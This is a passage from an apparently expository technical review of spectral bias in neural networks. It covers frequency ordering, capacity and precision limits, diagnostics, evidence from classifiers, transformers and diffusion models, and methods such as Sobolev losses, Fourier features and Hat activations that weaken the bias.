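Wang and Gu tested their bounds on all 496 pairs of 32 frequencies. Their sharpest bounds established an order for 206 pairs with Legendre polynomials of unequal norm and for 317 pairs with weighted waves, and the lower frequency came first in every one. The bounds don't determine the order of the remaining pairs, so those pairs are not counterexamples.

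Two waves in the same target can interfere with each other. The theorem for this case requires capacities that add up to more than 1 and limits the difference between the amplitudes. In one test, the target contained two waves of equal amplitude, with 0.5 and 9.5 cycles across the interval. With the Legendre basis, the error fell below 10% for good after 6 steps for the slow wave and 111 for the fast one. With weighted waves, it took 8 and 47 steps. A large difference in amplitude can change the order in which the waves are learned, which could not happen if each wave were an eigenfunction.

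### Width and depth

Neural networks have no equally clean factorisation, because training changes the basis functions. The available results bound what a network of a given size can represent or learn.

In the bound of Rahaman and colleagues on high-frequency components, both the number of linear regions and the steepest slope depend on the network's size. With d inputs, L hidden layers of m units and no weight larger than B in size, the slope is at most

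B^(L+1) · √d · mᴸ.

For fixed B, the bound is polynomial in the width and exponential in the depth. With B = 0.1 and m = 256, each extra layer multiplies the bound by 25.6. Bounds on the number of regions grow in a similar way. This agrees with their experiment on a spike, in which depth helped more than width. But networks need not come close to the bound. Common initialisations use weights of size about 1/√m, and the slope of such a network does not grow with m as the bound allows.

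Deeper networks may also learn faster. In 2020, Xu and Zhou proposed the deep frequency principle. They split a trained network at a hidden layer and treated the later layers as a separate network that takes that layer's features as input. In their experiments, the target as a function of those features shifted towards lower frequencies for deeper layers. The later layers would then have an easier function to learn, much as bending the data into a flower-shaped curve made a high-frequency signal easier for Rahaman and colleagues' network to learn. The principle is an empirical observation and does not explain how the earlier layers learn these features.

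Networks with fewer weights than training examples can follow the training-time filter as well. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Implicit Bias of MSE Gradient Optimization in Underparameterized Neural Networks*, prove this for two-layer networks with smooth activation functions in which both layers train. Ignoring constants and logarithms, learning all the eigenfunctions with eigenvalues of at least λ to a squared error of order ε requires

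- a width of order d/(ελ⁴), for d inputs, and
- a number of examples of order P/(ελ⁴), for P weights.

These conditions are sufficient, but narrower networks might also succeed. The required width depends on the target, not on the number of examples. If the eigenvalues fell like 1/k², doubling the highest frequency would multiply the required width by 256. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, the eigenvalues eventually fall faster than any power of k, so the required width grows even faster.

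The proof works because decay limits the error caused by changes in the kernel. If the kernel differs from its ideal value by at most δ, the resulting error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ is at most δ/λ times the size of the initial residual. Training corrects such errors quickly in patterns with large eigenvalues. Bowman and Montúfar also show that, with a suitable stopping time, the squared error on new inputs is at most 4ε plus four times the squared size of the part of the target outside the span of the chosen eigenfunctions.

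Even when a network has the capacity to represent a function, few of its possible weight settings may do so. Zhang and colleagues bound the probability that a two-layer ReLU network with random, bounded weights comes close to a given target. For a target that oscillates at frequency ν in every direction, the bound has the form exp(−Cnν⁴), where n is the width and C does not depend on n or ν. A random starting point is therefore very unlikely to be near a solution, but this doesn't prove that training fails, because gradient descent does not pick weights at random.

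### Finite precision

Rounding errors can keep a network from capturing frequencies that it can represent in theory. Zhang and colleagues show this by comparing two bases for the same set of piecewise linear functions on the interval from −1 to 1. One consists of ReLU units with fixed switching points, and the other of hat functions, which are tent-shaped and nonzero only near one grid point each. In exact arithmetic, the two bases have the same capacity at every frequency.

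ReLU units overlap with each other much more than hat functions do. Two ReLU units with neighbouring switching points are almost identical, and the eigenvalues of the matrix of overlaps between all the units fall like 1/k⁴. For hat functions on an even grid, the corresponding eigenvalues stay within a constant factor of each other.

A computer can find the best fit directly, without gradient descent, by solving a linear system that contains this matrix. Standard software discards eigenvalues smaller than nε times the largest, because rounding errors can exceed them. The number of units is n, and ε is the precision of the arithmetic, 2⁻²³ for single and 2⁻⁵² for double. The k-th mode is kept only if 1/k⁴ is at least about nε. Since representing k modes takes at least k units, the highest usable mode is about ε^(−1/5), which is 24 in single precision and 1,351 in double. Those modes have roughly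 12 and 675 cycles across the interval. With three inputs, the limits fall to about 6 and 55 modes in each direction.

The effect is easy to see for the target arctan(25x), which rises steeply near zero. The table shows the mean squared errors with evenly spaced grid points.

| Precision | Units | ReLU units | Hat functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single | 100 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Single | 1,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
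| Double | 100 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Double | 1,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

In single precision, ten times as many ReLU units gave a slightly larger error. Under the discard rule, raising n tenfold also raises the threshold tenfold, which lowers the highest remaining mode by a factor of about 1.8 and may explain the larger error.

Zhang and colleagues also set the threshold by hand, discarding eigenvalues below one millionth of the largest. With that threshold, and with its constant calculated for this interval, the 1/k⁴ rule predicts a cutoff of about 9 cycles. They used 2,000 ReLU units to fit three targets. Each target was the sum of two waves, and each wave contributed 0.5 to the target's mean square.

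| Cycles in the two waves | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| 2 and 6 | 0.0009 |
| 6 and 18 | 0.54 |
| 18 and 54 | 1.04 |

The fit captured both waves, then one, then neither, as the predicted cutoff implies.

A cutoff of this kind also removes noise. With noisy samples of a smooth target, the error against the clean function was 0.0022 at a threshold of 10⁻⁶ and 0.0095 at 10⁻⁹, where the fit kept more modes and therefore more noise. The fit with hat functions, which kept everything, had an error of 0.059.

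When Zhang and colleagues trained the network on the same noisy data with Adam, the error was 0.0037 in single precision and 0.0035 in double, so precision was evidently not the main limit there. Gradient descent on the output weights would need on the order of 24⁴ ≈ 330,000 steps to reach the 24th mode, and about 3 × 10¹² steps to reach the 1,351st. In double precision, training time will therefore usually become the limit long before numerical precision does.

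### Finding the limit

The diagnosis starts with the residual on the training points. If it is zero there but large on a finer grid, further training won't help, and the missing information has to come from more data or a different preference among the possible fits. If high-frequency error remains on the training points, three changes help identify the cause.

Training should run for many times more steps, because slow progress can look like a plateau. The error in a pattern with ηλ = 10⁻⁶ shrinks by only 1% in 10,000 steps. If training time is the limit, doubling the cutoff should take 4 times as many steps under the 1/k² rule and 16 times as many under the 1/k⁴ rule.

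For a model with fixed features and a single wave as its target, two measurements are enough for a rough estimate of capacity. If the wave has a single decay rate, Wang and Gu's formula for Γₜ gives

ℓ = Γₜ² / (2Γₜ − Γ₂ₜ).

Suppose the amplitude is 0.2 after 1,000 steps. If it reaches 0.36 after 2,000, the estimated capacity is 1 and the model needs more training time. If it reaches only 0.24, the estimated capacity is 0.25, and longer training alone will leave three quarters of the wave unlearned. When the wave is spread over several eigenvalues, the formula can only underestimate the capacity, because the model has barely begun to learn the slowest parts.

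Adding width or depth to the network changes the eigenvalues and the largest stable step size as well as the capacity. A fair comparison therefore uses the errors at which the original and enlarged networks level off, not their errors after the same number of steps. A quicker way to check whether capacity is the limit is to freeze the hidden layers and solve for the best output weights directly. If that removes the error, the existing hidden units were sufficient and training had not yet found the right output weights.

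**Raise the precision.** Repeating the run in double precision, with everything else unchanged, tests for rounding errors.

| Change | If the high-frequency error falls | If it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many more steps | Training time was a limit | Suspect capacity, precision or the optimiser |
| Larger network, trained until it levels off | Capacity was probably a limit | Suspect precision or the optimiser |
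| Double precision | Rounding was a limit | Suspect the optimiser, or a second limit that hides the benefit |

Removing one limit may expose another, so a single failed test does not rule out a possible cause of error. In the arctan example, adding ReLU units in single precision did not reduce the error. Switching to double precision with 100 units cut it by a factor of 56, and using ten times as many units then cut it by a further factor of about 13,000.

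Sometimes none of these changes helps. With Ganguli and Constantinescu's sawtooth, the difficulty was finding the right weights, and neither the training-time filter nor a measure of capacity describes that difficulty.

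## Does the bias appear in image classifiers and generative models?

Image classifiers fit slowly varying label noise before rapidly varying label noise. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, learn the general features of their training images long before they memorise individual images. Most of the evidence for transformers concerns a related property, how often a small change to the input changes the prediction. Nobody appears to have measured the order in which a large language model learns the different frequencies of its target function.

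### Substitutes for the Fourier transform

As with MNIST, a full Fourier transform of a function on CIFAR-10 images is infeasible, because each image has 3,072 pixel values and the number of possible waves is far too large. Random sampling can estimate the component of one chosen wave, but nearly all the components are far smaller than the sampling error.

The available substitutes each measure only part of how a network's output varies with its input. Adding a wave to the labels tests whether the network learns that wave. Evaluating the network along a line shows how its output varies in one direction, and making small random changes to an input tests how steady the prediction is nearby.

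### Adding waves to the labels

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues developed the first two of these methods for modern classifiers in 2021 and revised the work in 2022. They began by extending the MNIST noise test to ten classes. A CIFAR-10 label is a list of ten numbers, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They replaced each label y with

(1 − S(X)) y + S(X)/10, where S(X) = α[1 + sin(2πf(‖X‖ − μ))].

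Here ‖X‖ is the length of the vector of pixel values, μ is the average length over the data, and α is at most ½. The certainty of the new label oscillates as ‖X‖ changes from image to image, and f sets how quickly it oscillates.

They then trained a network on 50,000 relabelled images and computed two losses on 10,000 validation images, one against the original labels and one against labels with the same wave added. Their measure, noise fitting, is the first loss minus the second. It falls while the network learns the classes but not the wave, and rises once the network starts to learn the wave. A higher minimum means the network learned the wave more readily.

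All six convolutional networks tested showed spectral bias. They fitted the slowest waves almost immediately but never fitted the fastest ones in 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a given wave more readily, and weight decay delayed the learning of fast waves. The three least accurate networks did not fit a wave with f = 0.04 well.

That is a slow oscillation. Because the team standardised the pixel values, a typical image has length √3072 ≈ 55, and at f = 0.04 each cycle of the wave spans 25 units. Even at f = 0.1, the highest frequency tested, the wave completes only about five and a half cycles between length 0 and length 55. The result is still good evidence of spectral bias, because the comparison varies the frequency of the added wave and does not divide the error by a falling spectrum.

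The team used the same method, with waves along a single image pattern and f fixed at 0.038, and found that networks most readily learn functions that vary along low image frequencies. The experiment cannot separate the influence of the photographs from that of the convolutional architecture.

### Paths between images

Label noise requires a new training run for every frequency, and it alters the data whose influence one might want to study. The second method works on finished networks. It blends two validation images,

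X_λ = (1 − λ)X₀ + λX₁,

and records the predicted class probabilities as λ goes from 0 to 1. A Fourier transform of each probability along the path gives a set of amplitudes. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues averaged these over the classes and computed the share above 0.05 cycles per step, which is one cycle every 20 steps. Most paths had 50 to 100 steps.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
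| Paths within a class | 200 for each of 10 classes | 50 for each of 1,000 classes |
| Paths between classes | 200 for each of 45 pairs | 1,000 in total |
| Distance per step | 1 | 7 |
| Networks | 6 convolutional | 10 pretrained, including transformers |
| Test accuracy | 89.4% to 95.8% | 64.3% to 81.7% |

A step in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, covers seven times the distance, so the two sets of frequencies are not directly comparable.

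During training on CIFAR-10, the high-frequency share rose along paths between classes and fell along paths within a class. "Low frequencies first" is therefore only a partial description, because the function becomes smoother in some places as training continues. More accurate networks had a larger gap between the two kinds of path. The gap also grew with more training images, more effective data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) and self-distillation, in which a network learns from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself.

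The gap also grew during training in all ten ImageNet networks. Within classes, the high-frequency share fell in some networks, such as the ResNets, but rose in others, such as the CoAtNets, which combine convolution with attention. ResNet50 varied more rapidly within classes whose images differ more from each other, but the two CoAtNets showed no such clear relation.

Some of the rise between classes is unavoidable because, as the team points out, the prediction has to change somewhere on the way from a cat to a truck. The Fourier transform adds to the rise because it again treats a difference between the two ends of a path as a jump. More confident predictions make this jump larger, so part of the rise may reflect confidence rather than faster variation along the path.

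### What a straight path misses

The midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure. No such image occurs in the data, so a network may behave differently on it than on real images. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using curved paths through realistic images, which a generative model could supply.

A path also reveals only variation along its own direction. If a wave of frequency k makes an angle φ with the path, its measured frequency is k|cos φ|. For two random directions in 3,072 dimensions, |cos φ| is typically about 1/√3072 ≈ 0.018. A wave with one cycle per unit of distance would then appear to have about 0.018 cycles per unit, well below the cutoff of 0.05. Differences between photographs are not random directions, so the error is smaller for variation that follows the data. But a function could look smooth along thousands of paths and still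 oscillate quickly in other directions.

Adversarial attacks, which search for small input changes that alter a prediction, show that classifiers' outputs change abruptly in some directions. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) attacked a ResNet-50 that classified 96% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 0.03 and cut the accuracy to 41%.

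### Classifiers since 2025

Chang and colleagues also updated the path method for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They split each image into bands of low, middle and high image frequency and blended only one band at a time. Their measure of sensitivity is the total rise and fall of the correct class's score along the path, divided by the distance travelled. These are the results for three versions of CLIP, each fine-tuned on CIFAR-10:

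| Image network | Whole image | Low band | High band | Low ÷ high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.31 | 3.28 | 2.06 | 1.59 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.23 | 4.24 | 7.45 | 0.57 |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | 0.32 | 2.64 | 0.83 | 3.18 |

They conclude from the last column that the vision transformer has the strongest simplicity bias, but that column describes image frequency. The whole-image column is closer to measuring function frequency, and there the transformer is almost level with ResNet-50. Chang and colleagues reasonably object to such totals because a simple function with large outputs can score as high as a complicated one, but their ratio does not measure function frequency either.

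*Beyond Compression* (2026) reviews evidence that self-attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input, removes high image frequencies. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) lists as an open question whether vision transformers share the spectral bias of convolutional networks, and suggests that theirs may be weaker.

In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared architectures more directly by adding random noise to one patch of an image, or to one token (a word or part of a word) of a text, and counting how often the prediction changed. In the text tasks, the model judges whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions (QQP) mean the same thing.

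| Data | Transformers | Other networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 and 0.005 | ResNet-18 0.083, ConvMixer 0.083, DenseNet-121 0.367 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.010 | Convolutional 0.045, fully connected 0.051 and 0.056 |
| ImageNet | 0.019 | ConvNeXt 0.034 |
| MRPC | 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 |
| QQP | 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 |

The LSTM is an older network that reads text one token at a time. Noise levels differ between data sets, so values can be compared only within a row. The CIFAR-10 networks had similar training accuracy, which makes that comparison fair. ConvMixer also divides images into patches, so patches alone do not explain the transformers' low sensitivity.

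The transformer scored lower in every row, though the gap shrank when the noise was spread over the whole input. A prediction changes only if the noise pushes the input across a decision boundary, so a steep function can score low if most inputs lie far from a boundary. The experiments support the claim that trained transformers make steadier predictions, but they do not test the order in which transformers learn frequencies.

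### What could frequency mean for text?

Tokens have no natural order or spacing, so a sine wave over text has no obvious meaning. The usual mathematical substitute starts with inputs x₁, …, x_d that are each +1 or −1. Every function of such inputs is a unique sum

f(x) = Σ_U c_U ∏_{i∈U} xᵢ,

where U runs over all subsets of the inputs. The products take the place of waves, and the number of inputs in a product, its degree, takes the place of frequency.

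If f itself is always +1 or −1, its average sensitivity is the average number of inputs whose sign change would flip the output. Changing the sign of xᵢ reverses exactly those products that contain xᵢ, and it follows that

average sensitivity = Σ_U |U| c_U².

Sensitivity is the counterpart of the squared first-derivative seminorm. The product of four inputs has sensitivity 4, and the majority vote of three inputs, ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), has sensitivity 1.5.

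Vasudeva and colleagues prove that the NTK of a simplified transformer has these products as eigenfunctions. Its eigenvalues never increase with degree among even degrees or among odd degrees. They call this a weak spectral bias because it does not compare even degrees with odd ones, and it allows equal eigenvalues. The transformer uses linear attention, which omits the softmax function of standard attention.

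Experiments on such functions agree with the theorem. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that transformers learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs when both fit the training data almost perfectly. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) gives a reason related to the work on step size. A transformer that computes a highly sensitive function must be at a very steep minimum of the loss.

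The preference has limits. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer always has some input where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. FIRST, which returns the first bit, has no such input, because flipping that bit always changes the output. The theory therefore predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn FIRST, but they do learn it at practical lengths.

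The preference can also lead networks to learn the wrong function. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped input bits in the training data and tested on clean inputs. Transformers recovered majority votes over an odd number of bits, but usually failed on random functions of a few bits, even when their accuracy on noisy inputs was nearly optimal. The best predictor for noisy inputs is often simpler than the true function, and any good learner should find it, so this failure alone would not establish a bias. The team therefore constructed a wrong function that is about as accurate on noisy data as the true one, and transformers got stuck on the wrong one.

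For real text, the closest counterpart to spectral bias concerns how many tokens interact. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary four-layer transformer to fill in missing words in a collection of children's stories. They tested it on altered copies of the collection, each generated by a model that can capture interactions among at most 3, 9 or 33 tokens.

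| Largest interaction in the copy | When the test loss levelled off |
| --- | --- |
| 3 tokens | About 10,000 steps |
| 9 tokens | About 30,000 steps |
| 33 tokens | Still falling at 100,000 steps |

A small model trained to predict the next token showed the same order. The main weakness is the sampling method, which may have left some of the original longer interactions in the copies.

These results do not isolate a preference for simplicity. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks learn common patterns first, and that simple patterns happen to be common. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) does find that language models learn frequent data before rare data. "Frequent" here refers to how often data occurs, not how rapidly a function varies.

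### Learning and memorising in diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into an image in small steps. During training, the network receives a noisy image

Y = e^(−t)x + √Δ ξ, with Δ = 1 − e^(−2t),

where x is a clean image, ξ is random noise and t sets the noise level. The network learns to output −ξ/√Δ, which tells it how to remove the noise. With a finite set of images and unlimited noise, the function with the lowest possible loss leads every generated image back to a training image. At low noise, that function has to change abruptly between the neighbourhoods of different training images, so a preference for slow variation should delay memorisation.

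Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, derive such a delay from the NTK. They consider n images with d pixel values each and make m noisy copies of every image. In the kernel regime, a pattern with eigenvalue λ takes a time of order nm/(dλ) to learn. When n is much larger than d, but much smaller than d², the relevant eigenvalues fall into two groups:

| What the patterns describe | Eigenvalue | Learning time |
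| --- | --- | --- |
| Variation shared by the whole data set | Order nm/d | Order 1 |
| Noise that distinguishes copies of the same image | Order m | Order n/d |

All nm noisy images contribute to the shared patterns, so the eigenvalues of these patterns grow with n, while those of the noise patterns do not. Doubling the number of images therefore roughly doubles the time before memorisation begins. The noise patterns are absent when m = 1, as in ordinary regression with one noisy label per example.

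With more data, the first group splits by polynomial degree, which corresponds to frequency here. The network takes time of order d^(p−1) to learn patterns of degree p, so it learns low degrees first. It memorises the training data only after it has learned every degree that the data can support. Training to the end leaves an error that does not shrink as n grows, but stopping at the best time avoids this error.

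The team tested the theory on 32 × 32 grey images from CelebA, a collection of face photographs. They first used the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network, with n between 256 and 3,072 and m = 8. Keeping only the r patterns with the largest eigenvalues imitates early stopping. With all nm patterns, every generated face copied a training image. The r needed for plausible faces hardly depended on n, while the r at which copying began was proportional to n. For large n, the test error was lowest near r = n. With few images, copying began before the faces reached their best quality.

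They then trained an ordinary U-Net, a convolutional network common in diffusion models, on 256 faces. Its kernel changed during training, but the gap between the two groups remained. The share of generated images that copied a training image rose from 0 to 0.86. In another run, they added a penalty that suppresses patterns beyond the n-th eigenvalue. The network copied no training images in 10,000 steps, whereas about half of its images were copies without the penalty. Its test loss was no higher with the penalty.

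That intervention is stronger evidence than the match between the spectrum and the timing, because changing the suspected cause made the effect disappear. However, the test was small, and the theory gets one detail wrong, predicting about d patterns in the first group when the face data gave about n. The proofs also assume a constant kernel, a single noise level and a fixed set of noisy copies.

Within the first group, *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias* (2025) solves the training of simple linear denoisers and finds that they first learn the directions in which the data vary most. These directions all correspond to linear functions, so the bias here is towards the principal modes of the data rather than low function frequency. In experiments, deep fully connected networks followed the same order, but convolutional U-Nets instead learned small image patches quickly.

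### Smoothing an exact formula

Convolutional networks also restore damaged images, and a formula for the ideal output allows a direct test of smoothness in this task. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, January 2026) assumes that each output pixel depends only on a small patch of the input and that the same rule applies everywhere, then derives the function with the lowest possible error for a given training set. This function builds each image out of pixels from matching training patches.

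The formula closely predicted the outputs of trained networks, but it includes no preference for smooth functions. The team therefore made a second version that averages its output over random changes to the input with standard deviation ε = 0.05. This averaging multiplies the component at function frequency k by exp(−2π²ε²k²), which is 0.95 at k = 1 and 0.007 at k = 10.

On small images of faces, the smoothed version of the ideal function matched a trained U-Net better than the ideal function itself did, as spectral bias would predict. The improvement was 1 to 3 decibels (a 21% to 50% smaller mean squared difference). The smoothed version also restored the images better, by about 1 decibel. But the team notes that the averaging also imitates ordinary training, in which the network receives fresh noise on every pass. The improvement could come from that noise as well as from a preference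 for low frequencies.

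## Can the bias be weakened or reversed?

Changing the loss, the inputs, the activation function or the optimiser can weaken spectral bias, and some losses make a network learn high frequencies first. In the kernel regime, changing the loss or optimiser affects the order of learning but not the final learned function, while changing the inputs, activation function or initial weights can affect both. Most of the evidence comes from small networks that fit sums of waves. Several of the remedies also remove the bias's protection against noise.

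### Sobolev losses

The ordinary squared loss counts an error of a given size equally at every frequency. Suppose the loss instead gives frequency k a weight wₖ, so that it equals ½ Σ wₖ|rₖ|², where rₖ is the residual's component at k. Its slope with respect to rₖ is wₖrₖ. In the kernel regime, when waves are the eigenfunctions, the residual then follows

drₖ/dt = −wₖλₖrₖ.

The squared Sobolev norm of order s weights the squared error at frequency k by wₖ = (1 + k²)ˢ, so using it as the loss multiplies the rate at which the network learns that frequency by wₖ. If λₖ is proportional to 1/k², the rate at high frequencies is proportional to k²ˢ⁻². Order 0 is the ordinary loss, order 1 roughly equalises the rates, and any order above 1 reverses the bias, so the network learns high frequencies faster than low ones. A negative order strengthens the bias.

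*Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (Yu, Yang and Townsend, 2023) proves a version of this result for wide two-layer ReLU networks, using the weight (1 + k)²ˢ, which grows at the same rate. In one test, the networks were fitted to a sum of nine sine waves of equal amplitude, with frequencies 1 to 9, at 1,140 unevenly spaced points on a circle. Over 5,000 passes through the data, larger values of s favoured the higher frequencies, and with s above 2 the networks learned the higher frequencies first.

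The 1/k² rule predicts a reversal above s = 1, but it is too crude at such low frequencies. With the exact eigenvalues that Basri and colleagues derived for this kernel, frequencies 1 and 9 have equal rates at s ≈ 1.6, and frequencies 2 and 3 only at s ≈ 2.8.

The uneven spacing needs its own correction. Yu and colleagues weight each point so that the weighted sum approximates an integral over the whole circle, which makes points in crowded regions count for less. With these weights and s = 0, the number of steps needed to learn a single wave grew roughly like k², as it does for evenly spaced data.

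On a sphere of dimension d, the eigenvalues fall like k^−(d+1), so the rates become roughly equal at s = (d + 1)/2, which is also the Sobolev order of the kernel's RKHS norm. On an ordinary two-dimensional sphere that order is 3/2, and Yu and colleagues found a complete reversal there at s = 2.5. At these orders the Sobolev norm of a ReLU network is infinite, so the loss must omit frequencies above some maximum and no longer approximates a true Sobolev norm.

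Reversing the order can also slow training. The theorem requires the loss to include enough frequencies to distinguish all the training points, which for 1,140 points on a circle means frequencies up to 570. With s = 2, the highest of these has the largest rate and limits the step size. By the λ_max/λ estimate, frequency 9 then needs on the order of 2,700 steps, compared with about 280 under the ordinary loss. High frequencies are learned first partly because the low ones are now learned so slowly. Each step also multiplies the residual by a matrix with one row and one column per training point, and accurate integration weights can require a lot of data when there are many inputs.

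The final function need not change, for the same reason as with Levenberg–Marquardt training. In the kernel regime, training reaches the same minimum-norm fit whichever frequencies it learns first, provided the loss is zero only when every residual is zero. The order matters if training stops early.

### Matching the energy at each scale

A Sobolev loss fixes its weights in advance. Chakraborty, Mohan and Maulik (2025), in *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems*, let the target set them. They group frequencies into bins and add a penalty

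μ · average over bins of (1 − predicted energy / target energy)²

to the squared loss, with a small constant ε added to both energies. A 50% shortfall in energy then costs about the same in a weak bin as in a strong one.

They repeated the sine-wave experiment of Rahaman and colleagues, with the same six-layer ReLU architecture and amplitudes between 0.08 and 1.2. Because the network had only one input, they could compare the amplitudes at each frequency without using bins. After 60,000 steps, training with the ordinary squared loss gave a mean squared error of 0.202. The table shows the error with their penalty and with an alternative that penalises the difference between the Fourier transforms directly.

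| Weight μ | Energy-ratio penalty | Direct Fourier penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.206 | 0.302 |
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.226 |
| 10 | 0.081 | 0.381 |

The energy-ratio penalty cut the error by a factor of 11 at the best setting. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all weights, but their own results show none at μ = 0.1. The penalty also ignores phase, so a wave of the right height in the wrong place adds nothing to it. The squared loss is still needed to position the waves correctly.

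The choice of ε also involves a trade-off between the accuracy of the forecast and that of its energy spectrum. In forecasts of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaotic behaviour, the ordinary loss gave a forecast error of 0.211 and a relative spectrum error of 2,283. Setting ε = 10⁻⁶ gave the lowest forecast error, 0.131, but the spectrum was still very inaccurate, with an error of 1,081. Setting ε = 0 reduced the spectrum error to 0.36, with a forecast error of 0.163. As in the Poisson study, the frequencies here describe variation across output positions, so this result does not concern function frequency.

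The extra computation is small, since a fast Fourier transform of d output values takes on the order of d log d operations. The transform requires outputs on a regular grid.

### Sinusoidal input features

Changing the inputs changes the kernel. If a network receives the pair (cos 2πx, sin 2πx) instead of a number x between 0 and 1, the data lie on a circle. For a two-layer ReLU network with biases and a trained first layer, the kernel's eigenvalue at frequency 16 is then about 565 times smaller than at frequency 1. If the network receives (cos 32πx, sin 32πx) instead, the input goes around the circle 16 times as x goes from 0 to 1. A wave of frequency 16 in x now has frequency 1 on the circle, so the network learns it quickly.

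That pair alone is useless for most targets, because it has the same values at x and x + 1/16. The usual solution, known as Fourier features or positional encoding, is to supply several pairs at different frequencies. With both of the pairs above, scaled to have total length 1, frequencies 1 and 16 have nearly equal kernel eigenvalues. Frequency 8 is still learned slowly, because the network has to build it from nonlinear combinations of the features. The choice of features therefore favours particular frequencies but does not remove the bias everywhere.

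Such features are common in networks that map a position to a colour or a density, where fine detail matters. *Understanding the Spectral Bias of Coordinate Based MLPs Via Training Dynamics* (2023) reports that the features speed up convergence on high-frequency components, and that networks given raw coordinates show a larger gap between low and high frequencies.

The drawback, according to *On Regularizing Coordinate-MLPs* (2022), is that networks with these features, or with activation functions designed for the same purpose, lack the smoothness between training points that people expect from ordinary networks. This follows from the kernel. When its eigenvalues are equal, a fast wave and a slow wave that fit the data equally well each receive half of the amplitude.

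### Activation functions

How much a sine activation weakens the bias depends on the scale of the weights inside the sine. If only the output weights train, a layer of sine units has eigenvalues of the same form as the random sine features described earlier, with μ = 0 and σ the standard deviation of the inner weights. For a wave with 16 cycles between 0 and 1, the eigenvalue is about 10⁻²² times the eigenvalue at frequency zero when σ = 10, and about 0.6 times when σ = 100.

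Sine networks can show the bias in experiments. Hong, Siegel and colleagues observed it in shallow sine networks (*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, 2022). Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues trained ReLU, Gaussian and sine networks on a sum of six waves with frequencies from 5 to 30 cycles per unit of x (*How You Start Matters for Generalization*, 2022). All three learned low frequencies first, though at different speeds.

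Ramasinghe and colleagues also offer a proof that spectral bias is universal. They show that, for any network in current use, the rate of change of the output's Fourier component goes to zero as the frequency goes to infinity. Like the earlier theorems about the decay of Fourier components, this result does not determine the order in which a network learns any two given frequencies. It is therefore compatible with Hong and colleagues' finding that one activation function removes the bias over the range they tested.

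That function is the Hat, the tent shape whose nearly equal eigenvalues avoided the rounding errors of ReLU units in the arctan example. Hong and colleagues tested whether the Hat keeps this advantage in deep networks with every layer trained. Their target was a sum of ten waves of equal amplitude, with frequencies from 5 to 50, sampled at 200 points.

| | ReLU network | Hat network |
| --- | --- | --- |
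| Size | 6 layers of 256 units | 6 layers of 256 units |
| Initial weights | Normal, N(0, 0.04) | Uniform from −1 to 1 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Passes through the data | 80,000 | 800 |
| Training loss | About 10⁻³ | About 10⁻²² |

The Hat network fitted all ten frequencies at similar speeds. But the activation function may not be the only cause, because the Hat network also started with larger weights. Xu and colleagues had found that large initial weights can remove the clear order from low to high frequencies even without a new activation function. In a fairer comparison, both networks had the same initial weight distribution and initial learning rate, and were trained to reproduce a grey photograph from pixel coordinates. The Hat network captured fine detail that the ReLU network blurred.

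A network that learns all frequencies at the same speed also learns noise as quickly as the signal. Hong and colleagues added waves of different frequencies to a slowly varying target with two inputs and tracked the error against the clean target. The ReLU network's error curve depended strongly on the frequency of the added wave, because the network fitted higher-frequency noise later. The Hat network's curves were almost the same at every noise frequency, so it had no period in which it had learned the target but not the high-frequency noise.

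### High frequencies present at the start

The first residual includes the network's initial function. If that function contains a fast wave that the target lacks, training has to remove the wave, which takes as long as learning one. As in the three-weight example, a wave that is zero at every training point may never be removed.

Ramasinghe and colleagues demonstrated this with samples of sin πx taken one unit apart. The lowest-frequency wave that fits them has frequency 0.5, and a ReLU network with ordinary initial weights learned it. They trained another ReLU network on sin 10πx, which has frequency 5, before training it on the same samples. This network added the wave at frequency 0.5 but kept the one at frequency 5, and its training error was zero. The frequency-5 wave could remain because it has the same value at all points one unit apart, so it adds only a constant at the sample points.

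The activation function matters mainly because it affects the function the network computes before training. Networks with Gaussian activations started with high frequencies under a common initialisation and interpolated badly, but much smaller initial weights removed those frequencies and let the networks find the smooth fit. In another test with eight training points, adding layers to Gaussian and sine networks put more high frequencies into the initial function and made the final fit more erratic, while deeper ReLU networks were still smooth before and after training.

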